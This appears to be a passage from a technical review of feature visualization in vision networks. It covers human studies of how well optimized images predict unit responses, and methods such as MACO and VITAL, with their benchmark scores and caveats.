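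The theory suggests that simpler units are easier to understand from their optimized images, and the researchers tested this on 84 units in InceptionV1. Starting from each unit's 20 strongest photographs, they measured how much the gradient changed direction during the search. People found units easier to interpret when the gradient turned less at the very beginning (a correlation of −0.36). The relationship weakened when the researchers included all 512 steps. A second measure, based on how far the search strayed from a straight line, showed no relationship. The researchers describe the evidence as preliminary.

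Geirhos and colleagues also showed that people can build networks whose optimized images are misleading even though the networks behave almost normally on photographs. They recommend using optimized images to form hypotheses about a unit, then confirming those hypotheses with other evidence.

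## Whether stronger images help people predict a unit

Borowski and colleagues tested whether optimized images help people predict what a unit will respond to. They showed people either optimized images or natural example images for a channel of InceptionV1, then asked them which of two new photographs strongly activates that channel.

### The first experiments

In the basic version of the task, the participant saw nine images with very high activations on the right of the screen and nine with very low activations on the left. These reference images were either all photographs or all optimized. The researchers made the optimized ones with the method from *Feature Visualization*, maximizing the channel's mean activation for the right side and minimizing it for the left. Two test photographs appeared in the centre, one from each end of the channel's activation range. The participant chose the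 one they thought belonged with the high-activation references, rated their confidence and then learned the correct answer.

The first experiment had 10 participants, all familiar with convolutional networks, and covered 45 channels. The researchers picked 36 of the channels at random and the other nine because they seemed easy to interpret. The second experiment had 23 participants, 13 of them laypeople, and covered 80 channels. It also varied how many reference images people saw and whether these included images that activate the channel weakly.

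| Experiment | Reference images | Correct with optimized images | Correct with natural exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Nine strong, nine weak | 82% ± 4 | 92% ± 2 |
| Second | Nine strong, nine weak | 72% ± 4 | 91% ± 3 |
| Second | One strong | 64% ± 5 | 73% ± 4 |

The ranges are two standard errors. In the first experiment, people who saw no reference images scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. Optimized images therefore help, but less than photographs do. In the second experiment, with nine references of each kind, people made about three times as many mistakes with optimized images as with photographs (28% against 9%).

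In the first experiment, people were also more confident with photographs and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster. Laypeople did about as well as experts. Photographs kept their advantage even for the channels picked as easy to interpret.

Some channels differed sharply from the average. For one channel, only four of ten participants answered correctly with optimized images, compared with nine with photographs. For another, nine answered correctly with optimized images and four with photographs. Ten answers per channel is too few to rule out chance, but optimized images may well help people predict some channels better than photographs do.

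To choose the photographs, the researchers ranked all 50,000 ImageNet validation images by channel mean. They planned to take the 200 strongest, divide them by rank into ten groups of 20, and give each participant one image from each group. Participants would then see a similar spread of activations without all seeing the same photographs. They did the same with the weakest images.

A programming error reduced the 200 images at each end to 110. As a result, the strong test photograph for a channel always ranked between 91st and 110th, within the top 0.22% of the images, and the weak one was always among the 20 weakest, the bottom 0.04%.

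### Higher activation without better prediction

The optimized images activated the channels about ten times as strongly as the photographs did, yet people predicted less accurately with them. Higher activation therefore doesn't guarantee a more helpful image. The optimized images also differ from photographs in colour, texture and composition, so the extra activation may not be what made them less helpful.

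Borowski and colleagues do not report testing their early-stopped images, which activated units as strongly as the photographs did, on people. Such a test would not have isolated the effect of activation, because the images also had much lower colour contrast than ordinary optimized images. A cleaner experiment would take images from the same search that reach, for example, one, three and ten times the natural maximum activation, give them all the same contrast, and compare how well people predict a unit's responses with each set.

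A later study, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, gives some indirect evidence. The researchers ran the same task on nine networks, with 84 randomly chosen units from each. They tested optimized images for seven networks, excluding the two vision transformers because they knew of no sound method for those.

For each unit, the researchers searched for optimized images that differed from one another as much as possible while still activating the unit at least as strongly as the best photograph. Requiring more variety usually lowers activation, so many of these images probably exceeded the natural maximum by much less than a factor of ten. Natural exemplars still helped people more in every network, which suggests that extreme activation is not the main reason optimized images help less.

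The adversarially trained ResNet-50 provides similar evidence. People did significantly better with its optimized images than with those of the standard ResNet-50. In *Don't trust your eyes*, adversarial training narrowed the gap in activation between optimized images and photographs. But it also changes how the images look, and people may have done better only because the images were clearer. Even for this network, natural exemplars helped people far more than optimized images did.

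Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy with optimized images. When people saw photographs, their confident answers were correct more often than their hesitant ones for almost all networks, but with optimized images this was true for at most two networks.

*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* recommends looking at several optimized images and choosing one by eye, instead of taking the one with the highest activation. This may give a more recognizable picture, but it also favours whatever the researcher expects to see. The researchers based this recommendation on looking at their own images and did not test whether the chosen ones help anyone predict a response.

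### Photographs as test images

One objection to these experiments is that using photographs as test images gives photographs an advantage as references. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want explanations of how units behave on natural inputs. They add that supporters of optimized images often claim these images show more precisely what a unit detects because they need not look natural. If so, optimized images should also help people predict responses to photographs.

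The reply defends the choice of test images well, but it doesn't show what the participants had learned. Borowski and colleagues explain on their project page that the task amounts to asking which central image is more similar to those on the right. As with the cows on grass, someone could match photographs of similar scenes without knowing which part of the scene the channel responds to. They could sort photographs this way, but they couldn't predict how the channel's response would change if part of a scene changed.

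In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, many of the same researchers used a task in which matching whole scenes doesn't help. They took a photograph that strongly activates a channel and made two copies, each partly hidden by a square patch 40% as wide as the image. They placed one patch where it lowered the activation most and the other where it lowered it least. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation.

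The experiment covered 18 InceptionV1 channels, with 50 online participants for each type of reference.

| Reference images | Correct |
|---|---|
| None | 60% ± 3 |
| Nine optimized images | 67% ± 4 |
| Other kinds, including natural exemplars | 66% to 67% |

The other kinds of reference images included a mixture of five photographs and four optimized images, and photographs blurred everywhere except in the patch that most affected the channel's activation. Only the condition without references differed significantly from the rest. Optimized images raised people's accuracy by about seven percentage points compared with no references, and the alternatives raised it by about as much.

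Simple rules did nearly as well. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less hidden gave 63% correct, as did choosing the copy whose patch covered the less varied area. Two of the researchers took the test and beat the online participants by only 1 to 6 percentage points, so carelessness by the participants is unlikely to explain their low scores.

The researchers also repeated the original task online, with 130 people for each type of reference, and got 84% correct with photographs and 65% with optimized images. Online testing therefore doesn't explain why this 19-point difference nearly disappeared in the occlusion task either. The most likely reason is that the two copies in the occlusion task show the same scene, which would mean that part of the photographs' original advantage came from matching scenes.

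Alternatively, the occlusion task may be too hard to reveal differences between kinds of reference. References of any kind raised accuracy by only about seven points, so even a sizeable difference in how informative they are could have too small an effect on accuracy to detect. People tended to do better when the two copies differed more in activation, so a version of the task with only large activation differences might separate the reference types more clearly.

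The result still counts against the claim that optimized images show what causes a unit's response better than photographs do. If people had learned from optimized images that a channel responds to a dog's ears and not to the rest of its head, they should have been better at judging which patch matters. Later researchers used similar occlusion tasks to test newer kinds of optimized image. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes one such test of MACO with 174 participants, and Görgün and colleagues ran another in a user study.

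### Which inputs an explanation should cover

The first experiments used only test photographs from the extremes of a unit's activations. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* also reports results for less extreme ones. For a standard ResNet-50 and one trained with CLIP, the researchers kept the same kind of references but took the strong test photograph from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations and the weak one from the other end.

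A photograph at the 99th percentile still activates a unit strongly, since only roughly 12,800 of the about 1.28 million images in ImageNet's training set would activate it more. Yet accuracy with natural exemplars fell sharply at this first step and kept falling at the next two. With optimized images, accuracy fell almost to chance at the 99th percentile, and the researchers did not test optimized images at the harder levels.

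People who do well on the extremes can therefore know very little about how a unit responds to ordinary photographs. The theorem in *Don't trust your eyes* allows this in the worst case, and here it happened with randomly chosen units of trained networks. The result also weakens the reply by Borowski and colleagues, because their test left out most of the natural inputs they want to explain.

The harder test might be unfair if units respond to one thing at high activations and to another at moderate ones. The researchers think this unlikely because the distribution of activations has a single peak and tapers off smoothly, with no separate cluster of strong responses. However, they show this for only 15 InceptionV1 units, and the harder test used two other networks. The distribution can also be smooth even when a unit responds to different things at different activations, as Goh and colleagues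 found some neurons do. If so, the test may be unfair, but images at the extremes are still an incomplete guide to the unit.

Explanations in words have the same problem. Suppose a unit responds to dogs and someone describes it as an animal detector. The photographs that activate it most strongly all contain animals, so the description fits them, even though cats and horses barely activate the unit. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) points out that judging a description only on strongly activating inputs measures recall, the share of those inputs that the description covers. Recall doesn't penalize a description for being too broad.

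Adding a weak test photograph, as Borowski and colleagues did, catches only some of these mistakes. If the weak photograph shows a car, a person who thinks the unit detects animals will still choose the dog. A photograph of a cat would expose the error, but if cats activate the unit slightly, such a photograph will rarely be among the 20 weakest of 50,000. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) describes a way for crowdworkers to judge written explanations on a wider range of inputs, at an estimated cost of $720 instead of $108,000. It compares methods of writing explanations and doesn't test optimized images against photographs.

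The weak reference images also let people answer by elimination. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps by replacing the strong references with photographs from the middle of the unit's ranking, 25,000th out of 50,000, and keeping the weak ones. These photographs carry little or no information about what the unit detects, so anyone relying only on them should have scored 50%.

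People scored 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. With the strong references in the earlier study, the scores were 83% and 80%. Strong natural exemplars therefore account for most, but not all, of the accuracy above chance. With 60.0% and 53.6% as the baselines, the transformer's units are slightly easier to interpret than the ResNet's, which reverses the original ranking.

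Elimination probably raised the scores in the first experiments too. Some participants told Borowski and colleagues that the choice was trivial when they could easily identify the weak test photograph. But elimination can't explain the whole advantage of photographs, because when people saw only one strong reference and no weak ones, they still did 9 points better with a photograph than with an optimized image. The advantage was 19 points when people saw nine strong and nine weak references.

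In a control experiment, Colin and colleagues varied the activation of the reference images and measured how well people predicted, but only within the natural range. Accuracy dropped when the references were photographs with middling activation. These photographs also differ in content from the strongest ones, so the drop shows that people need to see the feature, but leaves open whether activation beyond the natural maximum would help them further. In the main experiments, people clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected a feature to be active, or described the feature in words. They couldn't do either task by ruling out options, but they saw an optimized image, nine photographs and maps of the active regions together, so the results can't separate the optimized image's contribution from that of the photographs.

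## Fixing the Fourier magnitude: MACO

A search with a fixed norm can still put an image's contrast into fine patterns that photographs rarely contain. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) introduced MACO, which also fixes the Fourier magnitude of every frequency at its average across natural images and searches only over the phases.

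"Magnitude" in MACO's name refers to the image's Fourier spectrum, not the unit's response. MACO maximizes the activation without an upper limit, so its images can be super-stimuli. For their early-stopped images, Borowski and colleagues instead limited the activation and did not constrain the Fourier magnitudes.

### High frequencies in images for a vision transformer

The older method from *Feature Visualization* already searches over waves instead of pixels. It describes the image by one complex number z = a + ib for each frequency, multiplies it by a weight w that is larger for low frequencies, and inverts the Fourier transform F:

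x = F⁻¹(z · w).

A gradient step therefore changes low frequencies more than high ones. High-frequency patterns can still build up, because z can keep growing over many steps. To limit them, Olah and colleagues also shift, rotate and scale the image at random during the search, so that only patterns that survive these changes raise the activation on average.

Fel and colleagues checked the result on a vision transformer (ViT). They used the older method to optimize ten images for the logit of each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, averaged the images' Fourier magnitudes, and compared them with the average for ImageNet's training photographs. The optimized images had much more energy at high frequencies. The researchers did not see this excess in LeNet and VGG, two older convolutional networks.

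They suggest that the low-frequency weighting stops working in very deep networks. But vision transformers differ in more than depth, since they also cut the image into patches. Either way, the excess high-frequency content is a measurable way in which these images are out-of-distribution. It doesn't by itself prove that the images exploit the network, because a unit might really respond to fine texture.

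### The search over phases

Any complex number can also be written as re^(iφ), where r is the magnitude and φ the phase. MACO uses this form:

1. Take the Fourier transform of each image in a large natural set, such as ImageNet, and average the magnitudes at each frequency. The result, r, serves for every unit.
2. Give each frequency a random phase between −π and π.
3. Combine r with the phases and invert the transform to get an image.
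4. Add random noise between −0.1 and 0.1 to each pixel value, cut out a random crop that averages 25% of the image's size, and resize it.
5. Compute the unit's activation for the crop, and change the phases in the direction that raises it.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5, for 256 steps in total, then invert the transform once more to get the final image.

As a formula,

φ\* = arg max E[a(τ(F⁻¹(re^(iφ))))],

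where τ is a random combination of noise and crop, and E is the average over such combinations. The optimized image is x\* = F⁻¹(re^(iφ\*)).

The phases determine which shapes an image contains and where they are. A sharp edge forms where many waves rise at the same place. The same waves with random phases produce a cloudy texture with no objects in it. A colour image of 512 × 512 pixels has about 393,000 free phases, half the number of its pixel values, so the search can still produce a huge range of images.

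The researchers fixed the magnitudes partly on the grounds that people recognize objects mainly from phase, but the evidence on human vision is not uniform. One of the five studies they cite, Guyader and colleagues (2004), is subtitled "rapid scene categorization is an amplitude-based process". A network also need not rely on the same information as people, so the excess energy in the ViT images is the better argument for the method.

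The search maximizes the average activation over crops, not the activation for the whole finished image. Crops can come from almost anywhere in the image, so the search favors images that repeat the unit's preferred pattern in many places. When the network receives the whole image, its input contains many small copies of the pattern, which may activate the unit less than a single enlarged crop does. Anyone measuring the relative activation of a MACO image should therefore state whether the network received the whole image or a crop.

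MACO also produces a transparency mask. At each step of the search, it records how strongly the activation depends on each pixel, and it adds up these values across steps. Researchers use the totals to fade out areas that mattered little. The mask changes what people see, but the search works on the unmasked image.

### Why a fixed spectrum also fixes the norm

Parseval's theorem relates the pixel values xᵢ of an image to its Fourier coefficients Xₖ:

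Σ xᵢ² = (1/N) Σ |Xₖ|²,

where N is the number of pixels. In MACO, |Xₖ| = rₖ whatever the phases are, so

‖x‖² = (1/N) Σ rₖ².

The right-hand side contains no phases, so every image in the search has the same norm, as in the method of Erhan and colleagues. MACO is stricter because it also fixes how much each frequency contributes to that norm. A fine checkerboard that fills the frame can have the same norm as a photograph, but MACO cannot produce it because nearly all of its contrast is in a single frequency.

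The fixed norm is slightly lower than that of typical photographs, because MACO averages the magnitudes before squaring them. If the magnitude at each frequency has mean r and standard deviation r/2 across photographs, its average square is 1.25r², and the MACO image has 1/√1.25 ≈ 0.89 times the photographs' root-mean-square norm. Higher overall contrast therefore would not explain a MACO image activating a unit more strongly than the photographs do.

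This argument applies to the image before step 4, but the network receives a crop with added noise. A crop can have higher contrast than the whole image, and the noise adds energy at all frequencies, including high ones. Both public versions of the method also take a range of pixel values, meant to match the network. The default is −2.5 to 2.5 in Serre Lab's *Horama*, from the group that led the work, and −1 to 1 in the library described in DEEL's *Modern Feature Visualization (MaCo)*. Fixed magnitudes do not keep individual pixels within such a range, and clipping values outside it would change both the norm and the spectrum.

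Fixing the magnitudes can also keep an optimized image below the natural maximum. In an invented example, images consist of only two waves, one coarse and one fine, with average magnitudes in photographs of 12 and 5. A linear unit responds only to the fine wave, with a weight of 1, and every image in the table has the best possible phase.

| Image | Coarse wave | Fine wave | Norm | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
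| MACO image | 12 | 5 | 13 | 5 |
| Photograph of woven fabric | 5 | 12 | 13 | 12 |
| Best image with a fixed norm | 0 | 13 | 13 | 13 |

The MACO image has a relative activation of only 0.42, even with the best phase, because the average spectrum contains too little of the frequencies the unit responds to. If only the norm were fixed, the relative activation would be 1.08. In practice, units that detect fine, regular textures are most likely to show this effect, since photographs of such textures have spectra far from the average.

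### Plausibility, FID and transferability

Fel and colleagues introduced a benchmark of three scores for optimized images. They compared MACO with the older Fourier method and with a search over pixels, both of which used ten kinds of random transformation. They made 500 images with each method, every one for the logit of a different ImageNet class, in three networks: a ViT, a ResNetV2 and FlexiViT, a vision transformer that accepts different patch sizes.

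The plausibility score is the distance between an optimized image's activations in the network's intermediate layers and those of the nearest ImageNet image of the same class. A lower score means a more plausible image.

FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares two sets of images instead of single ones. It uses the activations that each set produces in a late layer of another network, Inception-v3. With means μ₁ and μ₂ and covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂,

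FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^(1/2)).

A lower FID is again better. Small image sets tend to inflate FID, so values from 500 images can be compared across these methods but not with values from studies that used many more images.

The table gives the researchers' 2023 results. Transferability is the share of optimized images that other classifiers assign to the intended class, averaged over six classifiers, including MobileNet, VGG-16 and DenseNet.

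| Score | Method | FlexiViT | ViT | ResNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility (lower is better) | MACO | 1473 | 1097 | 1248 |
| | Older Fourier method | 1815 | 1817 | 1837 |
| | Pixel search | 1866 | 1920 | 1933 |
| FID (lower is better) | MACO | 230.7 | 241.7 | 312.7 |
| | Older Fourier method | 250.3 | 257.8 | 318.2 |
| | Pixel search | 247.1 | 268.6 | 346.4 |
| Transferability (higher is better) | MACO | 81% | 64% | 91% |
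| | Older Fourier method | 40% | 40% | 38% |

MACO does best on every score, but by very different margins. Its plausibility distance is 19% to 40% lower than that of the older Fourier method, while its FID is only 2% to 8% lower. The benchmark doesn't include the plausibility distance of a new photograph of the same class, so we can't tell from it how close to natural a distance of 1097 or 1473 is.

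Plausibility is related to the layer-by-layer check in *Don't trust your eyes*, because both measure whether an image activates earlier units as photographs do. But plausibility is measured as a distance, which, unlike the correlation in that check, also grows with the strength of the activations. If an image activated the same neurons as a photograph but twice as strongly, the distance between them would equal the length of the photograph's activation vector. A low distance is therefore good evidence of natural processing, but a high one could come from a super-stimulus that the network processes normally.

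Transferability is closer to the test on a second model that could help with predictions for cortical neurons. The 91% for ResNetV2 suggests that those images don't depend on a peculiarity of that network, although all seven networks may share weaknesses. The score depends only on which class ranks first, so it doesn't show whether the image produces a higher activation in the other networks than the strongest natural image does.

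### What crops and noise do to the logit

Fel and colleagues removed the parts of MACO one after another on FlexiViT to see what each contributes, and recorded the average logit and two of the scores. Their caption calls the logit a "softmax value", but the reported values exceed 1, which is impossible for a softmax output.

| Version | Logit | Plausibility | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full MACO | 5.12 | 571.7 | 211.0 |
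| Without the transparency mask | 5.05 | 617.9 | 208.1 |
| Without mask or crops | 8.18 | 680.1 | 299.2 |
| Without mask, crops or noise | 11.7 | 707.3 | 324.5 |
| Full older Fourier method | 3.22 | 673.3 | 259.0 |
| Older Fourier method without random transformations | 12.4 | 735.9 | 312.5 |

The plausibility values can be compared only with one another, because they are on a different scale from those in the main benchmark, where full MACO scored 1473 on the same network.

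Without crops and noise, the MACO search reaches a logit 6.65 higher, and the older method gains 9.18 without its random transformations. In both cases, the images become less natural on both scores. Much of the activation that an unrestricted search can reach therefore comes with activity in earlier layers that is less like the activity photographs produce. We would expect this if the search were exploiting the network, but an image with an unusually strong, genuine feature would also differ more from photographs on the plausibility score.

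The effect of removing crops is hard to interpret because the search then directly maximizes the logit for the whole image. If the reported logit is also for the whole image, some increase is inevitable. The effect of removing the noise is easier to interpret. The noise has a standard deviation of only about 0.06, yet the logit rises by 3.5 without it, which suggests that part of the gain comes from faint patterns that the noise would hide.

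Fixing the magnitudes is not enough to make an image natural. The MACO version without mask, crops or noise still has the average spectrum of photographs, but its plausibility is worse than that of the full Fourier method, which doesn't constrain the spectrum. Its FID is worse even than that of the Fourier method without random transformations. Natural images contain some high-frequency energy, and a search can still arrange the phases of those frequencies into patterns that no photograph contains. The constraint seems to help mainly when combined with crops and noise, but the table doesn't fully separate these contributions because the two methods use different random transformations.

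A lower activation also doesn't always mean a more natural image. Full MACO has both a higher logit and better scores than the full Fourier method. The trade-off between activation and naturalness appears when researchers remove parts of one method, not when they compare the two full methods. Removing the mask complicates even this pattern, because it leaves the logit almost unchanged but worsens plausibility by 46, more than removing the noise does, though the researchers describe the mask's effect on the scores as insignificant.

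These numbers can't be compared with photographs, because the experiment includes no logits for natural images. All six versions would fall short of the natural maximum if the best photographs reached logits of 15 on FlexiViT, but five of them would exceed it if the best photographs reached only 4.

A rough calculation shows why full MACO might stay below the best photographs. If the other 999 logits were all 0, a target logit of 5.12 would give the class a probability of only 14%, compared with 99% for a logit of 11.7. The other logits are surely not all 0, but the result fits a later finding by Görgün and colleagues. They made MACO images at 224 pixels for ViT-L-32, another vision transformer, and the network assigned only 24.87% of them to the intended class. To test this for FlexiViT, researchers would need to run the photographs of each class through the network, subtract the average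 logit over all photographs from both the MACO image's logit and the best photograph's, and divide the first difference by the second.

### Whether MACO images help people

Fel and colleagues also tested MACO on people, using a version of the occlusion task, in which participants choose between two partly hidden copies of a photograph. They excluded 17 of the 191 participants who did significantly worse than chance, leaving 174 in the analysis. Each person answered 57 questions, covering 19 classes in VGG-16, a ResNet-50 and a ViT.

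In a pilot study with 42 people, the researchers placed the second patch where it lowered the activation least, which was often on the background. Even participants without reference images got 83% right. In the main study, the researchers instead placed the second patch over another object or a different part of the same object.

One group saw no reference images. The others saw four images made with the older Fourier method, with MACO, or with MACO and its mask. Compared with no references, MACO raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.92 without the mask and by 0.69 with it, where the odds are the probability of a correct answer divided by that of a wrong one. Both versions did significantly better than the older method, which was not significantly better than no references.

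If people without references were right 60% of the time, for example, these differences would mean accuracies of about 79% for MACO without the mask, 75% with it and 66% for the older method. The mask is meant to show people what matters, but it did not help significantly.

Units in the ViT were harder to predict than those in the other two networks. The researchers conclude that MACO helps people understand deeper models while the older method does not. Their statistical analysis supports a benefit across the three networks taken together, but it assumes the benefit is the same in each, so it doesn't show a larger one for the ViT.

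All the units were class logits, such as "peacock" or "broccoli". A participant who recognized a peacock in the reference images could choose the copy that showed more of the bird. Giving participants the class name instead of images would help test how much this matters. The study also had no group with natural exemplars, so it doesn't show whether MACO closes the gap that Borowski and colleagues found between optimized images and photographs. *Sparks of Explainability* adds that testing single neurons may be inadvisable, because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things, and proposes repeating the study with meaningful combinations of neurons.

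Fel and colleagues warn that a realistic image is not necessarily a good explanation. An optimized image may have to depart from the spectrum of natural images to show what a network has learned, including features it relies on by mistake, and it would then score worse on their benchmark. If a unit exploits a high-frequency artefact in its training data, an accurate image of its preference would look unnatural. The fabric example shows how a constraint could hide even an ordinary preference.

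Even with a natural spectrum, MACO images for the ViT contained faint "phantom" objects in unexpected colours. The researchers take these as a sign that the network is largely insensitive to hue, probably because its training included photographs with altered colours.

### Later versions and uses

The public versions of MACO differ from the published experiment in ways that could change the activation reached. Serre Lab's version defaults to images 1,000 pixels wide, 1,000 steps and crops of 20% to 25% of the image's size. DEEL's version keeps the original 512 pixels and 256 steps, but its crops shrink from 50% to 5% during the search. The large early crops favor broad-scale arrangement, while the smaller later ones favor detail. A study that reports activations for MACO images should therefore also give these settings.

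*Feature Accentuation* tested a version of MACO that starts from a photograph and keeps that photograph's magnitudes instead of the ImageNet average. The patterns that can appear then depend on the photograph. A picture of a smooth wall, for example, has little of the high-frequency energy needed for fur. On InceptionV1, the results were slightly noisier and had lower contrast than those of the older Fourier method. The researchers judged MACO too restrictive for this purpose and used the older method for their main experiments, but suggested that MACO might suit deeper networks.

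Researchers have also used MACO for units other than single neurons. The Serre Lab's *LENS Project* website shows optimized images for concepts in a network trained on ImageNet. Each concept is a direction in the network's activations. A method called CRAFT finds these directions by splitting the activations into a small number of recurring patterns. Visitors can click on an optimized image to compare it with the pieces of photographs that activate the concept most.

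*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applied MACO to features that several networks share. The researchers trained one sparse autoencoder with 6,144 features on DINOv2, SigLIP and a ViT, three transformers trained in different ways. For each feature, they optimized a separate image through each network. Simple patterns such as curves and crosses came out much larger for DINOv2 than for the other two. For a feature that responds to brown grass in photographs, some of the optimized images also contained birds, which suggests that animals influence the feature too.

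Such a difference could reflect what each network has learned, or something that the search found in only one of them. Researchers could test this by showing the image optimized for DINOv2 to all three networks, then comparing the shared feature's activation in each network with that network's maximum for the feature on natural images.

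## Matching the activations of natural images: VITAL and EnergyDPS

MACO fixes an image's Fourier magnitudes but still maximizes the unit's activation. Other methods instead look for images whose activations match those of natural images, either in the unit itself or in the layers before it.

### Stopping at a natural level

The simplest version keeps the usual search and ends it early. Nguyen and colleagues mention that a researcher may stop once the activation reaches a chosen threshold. A search can also aim at a level directly by minimizing

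(a(x) − t)²,

where t is the target, such as the natural maximum. If the activation overshoots t, this search brings it back down.

Setting t to the natural maximum makes the relative activation 1 by construction, but it barely constrains the image. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 pixel values, and the target is a single equation in all of them. Very many images satisfy it, and which one a search finds depends on where it starts.

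Stopping the search early can leave an image noisier than continuing would. Suppose a linear unit has weights w with norm 1, and the search starts from noise that has norm 10 and gives an activation of 0. Each step adds a small multiple of w and leaves the noise unchanged. At an activation of 4, the image is the noise plus 4w, and the noise still makes up 86% of its squared norm. At an activation of 40, the noise would make up only 6%. This may partly explain why Borowski and colleagues' early-stopped images looked no more natural than their other optimized images.

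### VITAL: matching earlier layers

Görgün and colleagues replace the single target with many thousands. Their method, VITAL, compares the optimized image with reference photographs in several of the network's layers. For a class logit, the references are 50 random training photographs of the class. The comparison treats each channel separately:

1. For each reference photograph, sort the channel's activations at all positions from highest to lowest.
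2. Average the sorted lists, so that r(1) is the average highest activation, r(2) the average second highest, and so on.
3. Sort the optimized image's activations in the same way to get z(1), z(2) and so on.
4. Change the pixels to bring each z(k) closer to r(k).

The loss is

L(x) = Σ mean[(z(k) − r(k))²],

where the mean covers all channels and ranks in a layer, and the sum covers the layers. In some versions, the researchers add small penalties for total variation and for the image's norm.

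In an invented example, a channel has four positions. One reference photograph produces activations of (0, 8, 0, 2) and another produces (6, 0, 0, 0), so the average of the sorted lists is (7, 1, 0, 0). An image that repeats the channel's pattern everywhere might produce (12, 12, 12, 12). Activation maximization would favour this image, but its loss is 108.5. An image that produces (0, 0, 7, 1) has a loss of 0.

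The loss ignores where in the image a channel is active, so only the deeper layers, whose channels respond to arrangements of parts, encourage sensible placement of the parts. Görgün and colleagues report that VITAL loses local detail and sometimes produces unrealistic structure, as in its image of a Persian cat, and that its images of complex scenes, such as an ambulance, are hard to interpret. Averaging can also set a target that no photograph meets. For example, if a channel's activation at a given rank is 10 in half the reference images and 0 in the other half, the target is 5.

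In a ResNet-50, matching the activations of the last block also determines the logits, because the network averages each channel of that block over all positions and computes each logit as a weighted sum of these averages. If VITAL matched the last block perfectly, every channel average, and therefore every logit, would equal its average over the reference images. The optimized image would then have a typical logit for its class and could not be a super-stimulus, unless all the references had the same logit as the best photograph.

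For the class "tiger", VITAL's image had a reported probability of 0.8609, close to the 0.8625 for photographs. DeepInversion, an older method that raises the logit while matching some statistics of the layers, reached 0.9984.

Units inside the network have no class label, so they need different references. The researchers cut training images into patches, enlarge them, and keep the 50 that activate the unit most, each from a different image. They also multiply each activation in earlier layers by its relevance, an estimate of how much it contributed to the unit's activation. Without this step, the optimized image for a unit that responds to animal faces might be full of grass, because patches with faces often also contain grass.

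Relevance can make an image more accurate but harder to recognize. When the researchers applied it to the logit for "agaric", a kind of mushroom, the image kept the cap but lost the stem. They see this as a trade-off between showing what the network uses and showing an object that people recognize.

### Scores and user studies

Görgün and colleagues made three images for every ImageNet class in each of five networks. The table gives the share of images that the network itself assigned to the intended class and the share that CLIP matched to the right class name.

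| Network | MACO, own network | VITAL, own network | MACO, CLIP | VITAL, CLIP | Photographs, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 29.4% | 99.9% | 12.9% | 66.6% | 69.1% |
| ConvNeXt-base | 66.1% | 99.97% | 7.2% | 63.5% | 65.7% |
| DenseNet121 | 9.2% | 99.9% | 9.3% | 58.7% | 70.6% |
| ViT-L-16 | 44.3% | 99.8% | 3.9% | 68.2% | 64.8% |
| ViT-L-32 | 24.9% | 89.6% | 17.5% | 56.0% | 65.8% |

The network's own classifications of VITAL's images are weak evidence for the method, because matching the late-layer activations of class photographs nearly guarantees the right class. VITAL also beat MACO on FID in every network, but this is weak evidence for the same reason, since FID compares late-layer activations too. The search did not use CLIP, so CLIP's results are stronger evidence. By that measure, VITAL's images are almost as recognizable as photographs in three of the networks.

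MACO may be able to do better than it did here, since other classifiers recognized most of the MACO images that Fel and colleagues made for a ResNetV2. Görgün and colleagues also made MACO images at 1,024 pixels. They found these easier to read, but the ResNet-50 classified only 2.1% of them correctly, so image size evidently matters a great deal.

DeepInversion shows that natural activations in a late layer do not make an image recognizable. In the ResNet-50, its images had a better FID than VITAL's (35.8 against 58.8), and the network classified all of them correctly. In the map of five dog breeds, they fell into the same clusters as photographs of the right breeds. Yet Görgün and colleagues found it hard to see a dog in the images, and CLIP picked the right class for only 29.9% of them. When the researchers used VITAL to match only a late block, the image had more structure but also more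 high-frequency noise, while matching only an early block produced mainly colours and textures.

For 90 units inside the ResNet-50, the researchers compared the activations of optimized images with those of the 50 ImageNet images that activate each unit most. A random VITAL image activated the unit more strongly than a random one of these photographs about 56% of the time, so VITAL, which aims to match the activations of natural images, roughly equalled them. The figure was 26% for MACO and 31% for the older Fourier method, which both maximize activation. Random crops and other transformations during the search probably limit the activations these two methods reach. VITAL's slight lead over the photographs may come from its references, since a unit's preferred pattern can fill an enlarged patch.

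In one study, 58 participants rated how well each image fitted a class name, rated how well images for inner units fitted the unit's strongest patches, and described images in their own words. VITAL did best in all three tasks. The second task favored VITAL because it had optimized its images to match such patches. The free descriptions are better evidence. Their median similarity to the true class name, measured with a text model, was more than 0.2 higher for VITAL than for the other methods.

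Another 42 people did an occlusion task for four class logits and nine inner units.

| Method | Correct, class logits | Correct, inner units |
|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 100% | 95.2% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | not tested |
| MACO | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| Older Fourier method | 90.5% | 87.3% |

These percentages are based on 42 answers per method for class logits and 126 for inner units, so VITAL's lead over MACO is three answers for class logits and eight for inner units. The researchers do not report results for people who saw no reference images or only natural exemplars. Fel and colleagues' pilot study had shown that people can do well in a similar task without references.

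### How far the references decide the image

For class logits, VITAL's standard loss does not include the logit. The choice of logit only determines which photographs VITAL uses. If someone swapped the final weights for "goldfish" and "hartebeest", the logit labelled "goldfish" would respond to antelopes, but VITAL would still produce a goldfish from the goldfish photographs. Its image shows how the earlier layers represent a class, which is not quite the same as what activates the logit most strongly.

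Görgün and colleagues varied the references for the ResNet-50:

| References | Correct, own network | Correct, CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| 5 training photographs | 99.5% | 57.6% |
| 50 training photographs | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| 100 training photographs | 99.8% | 65.7% |
| Test photographs | 99.3% | 61.6% |
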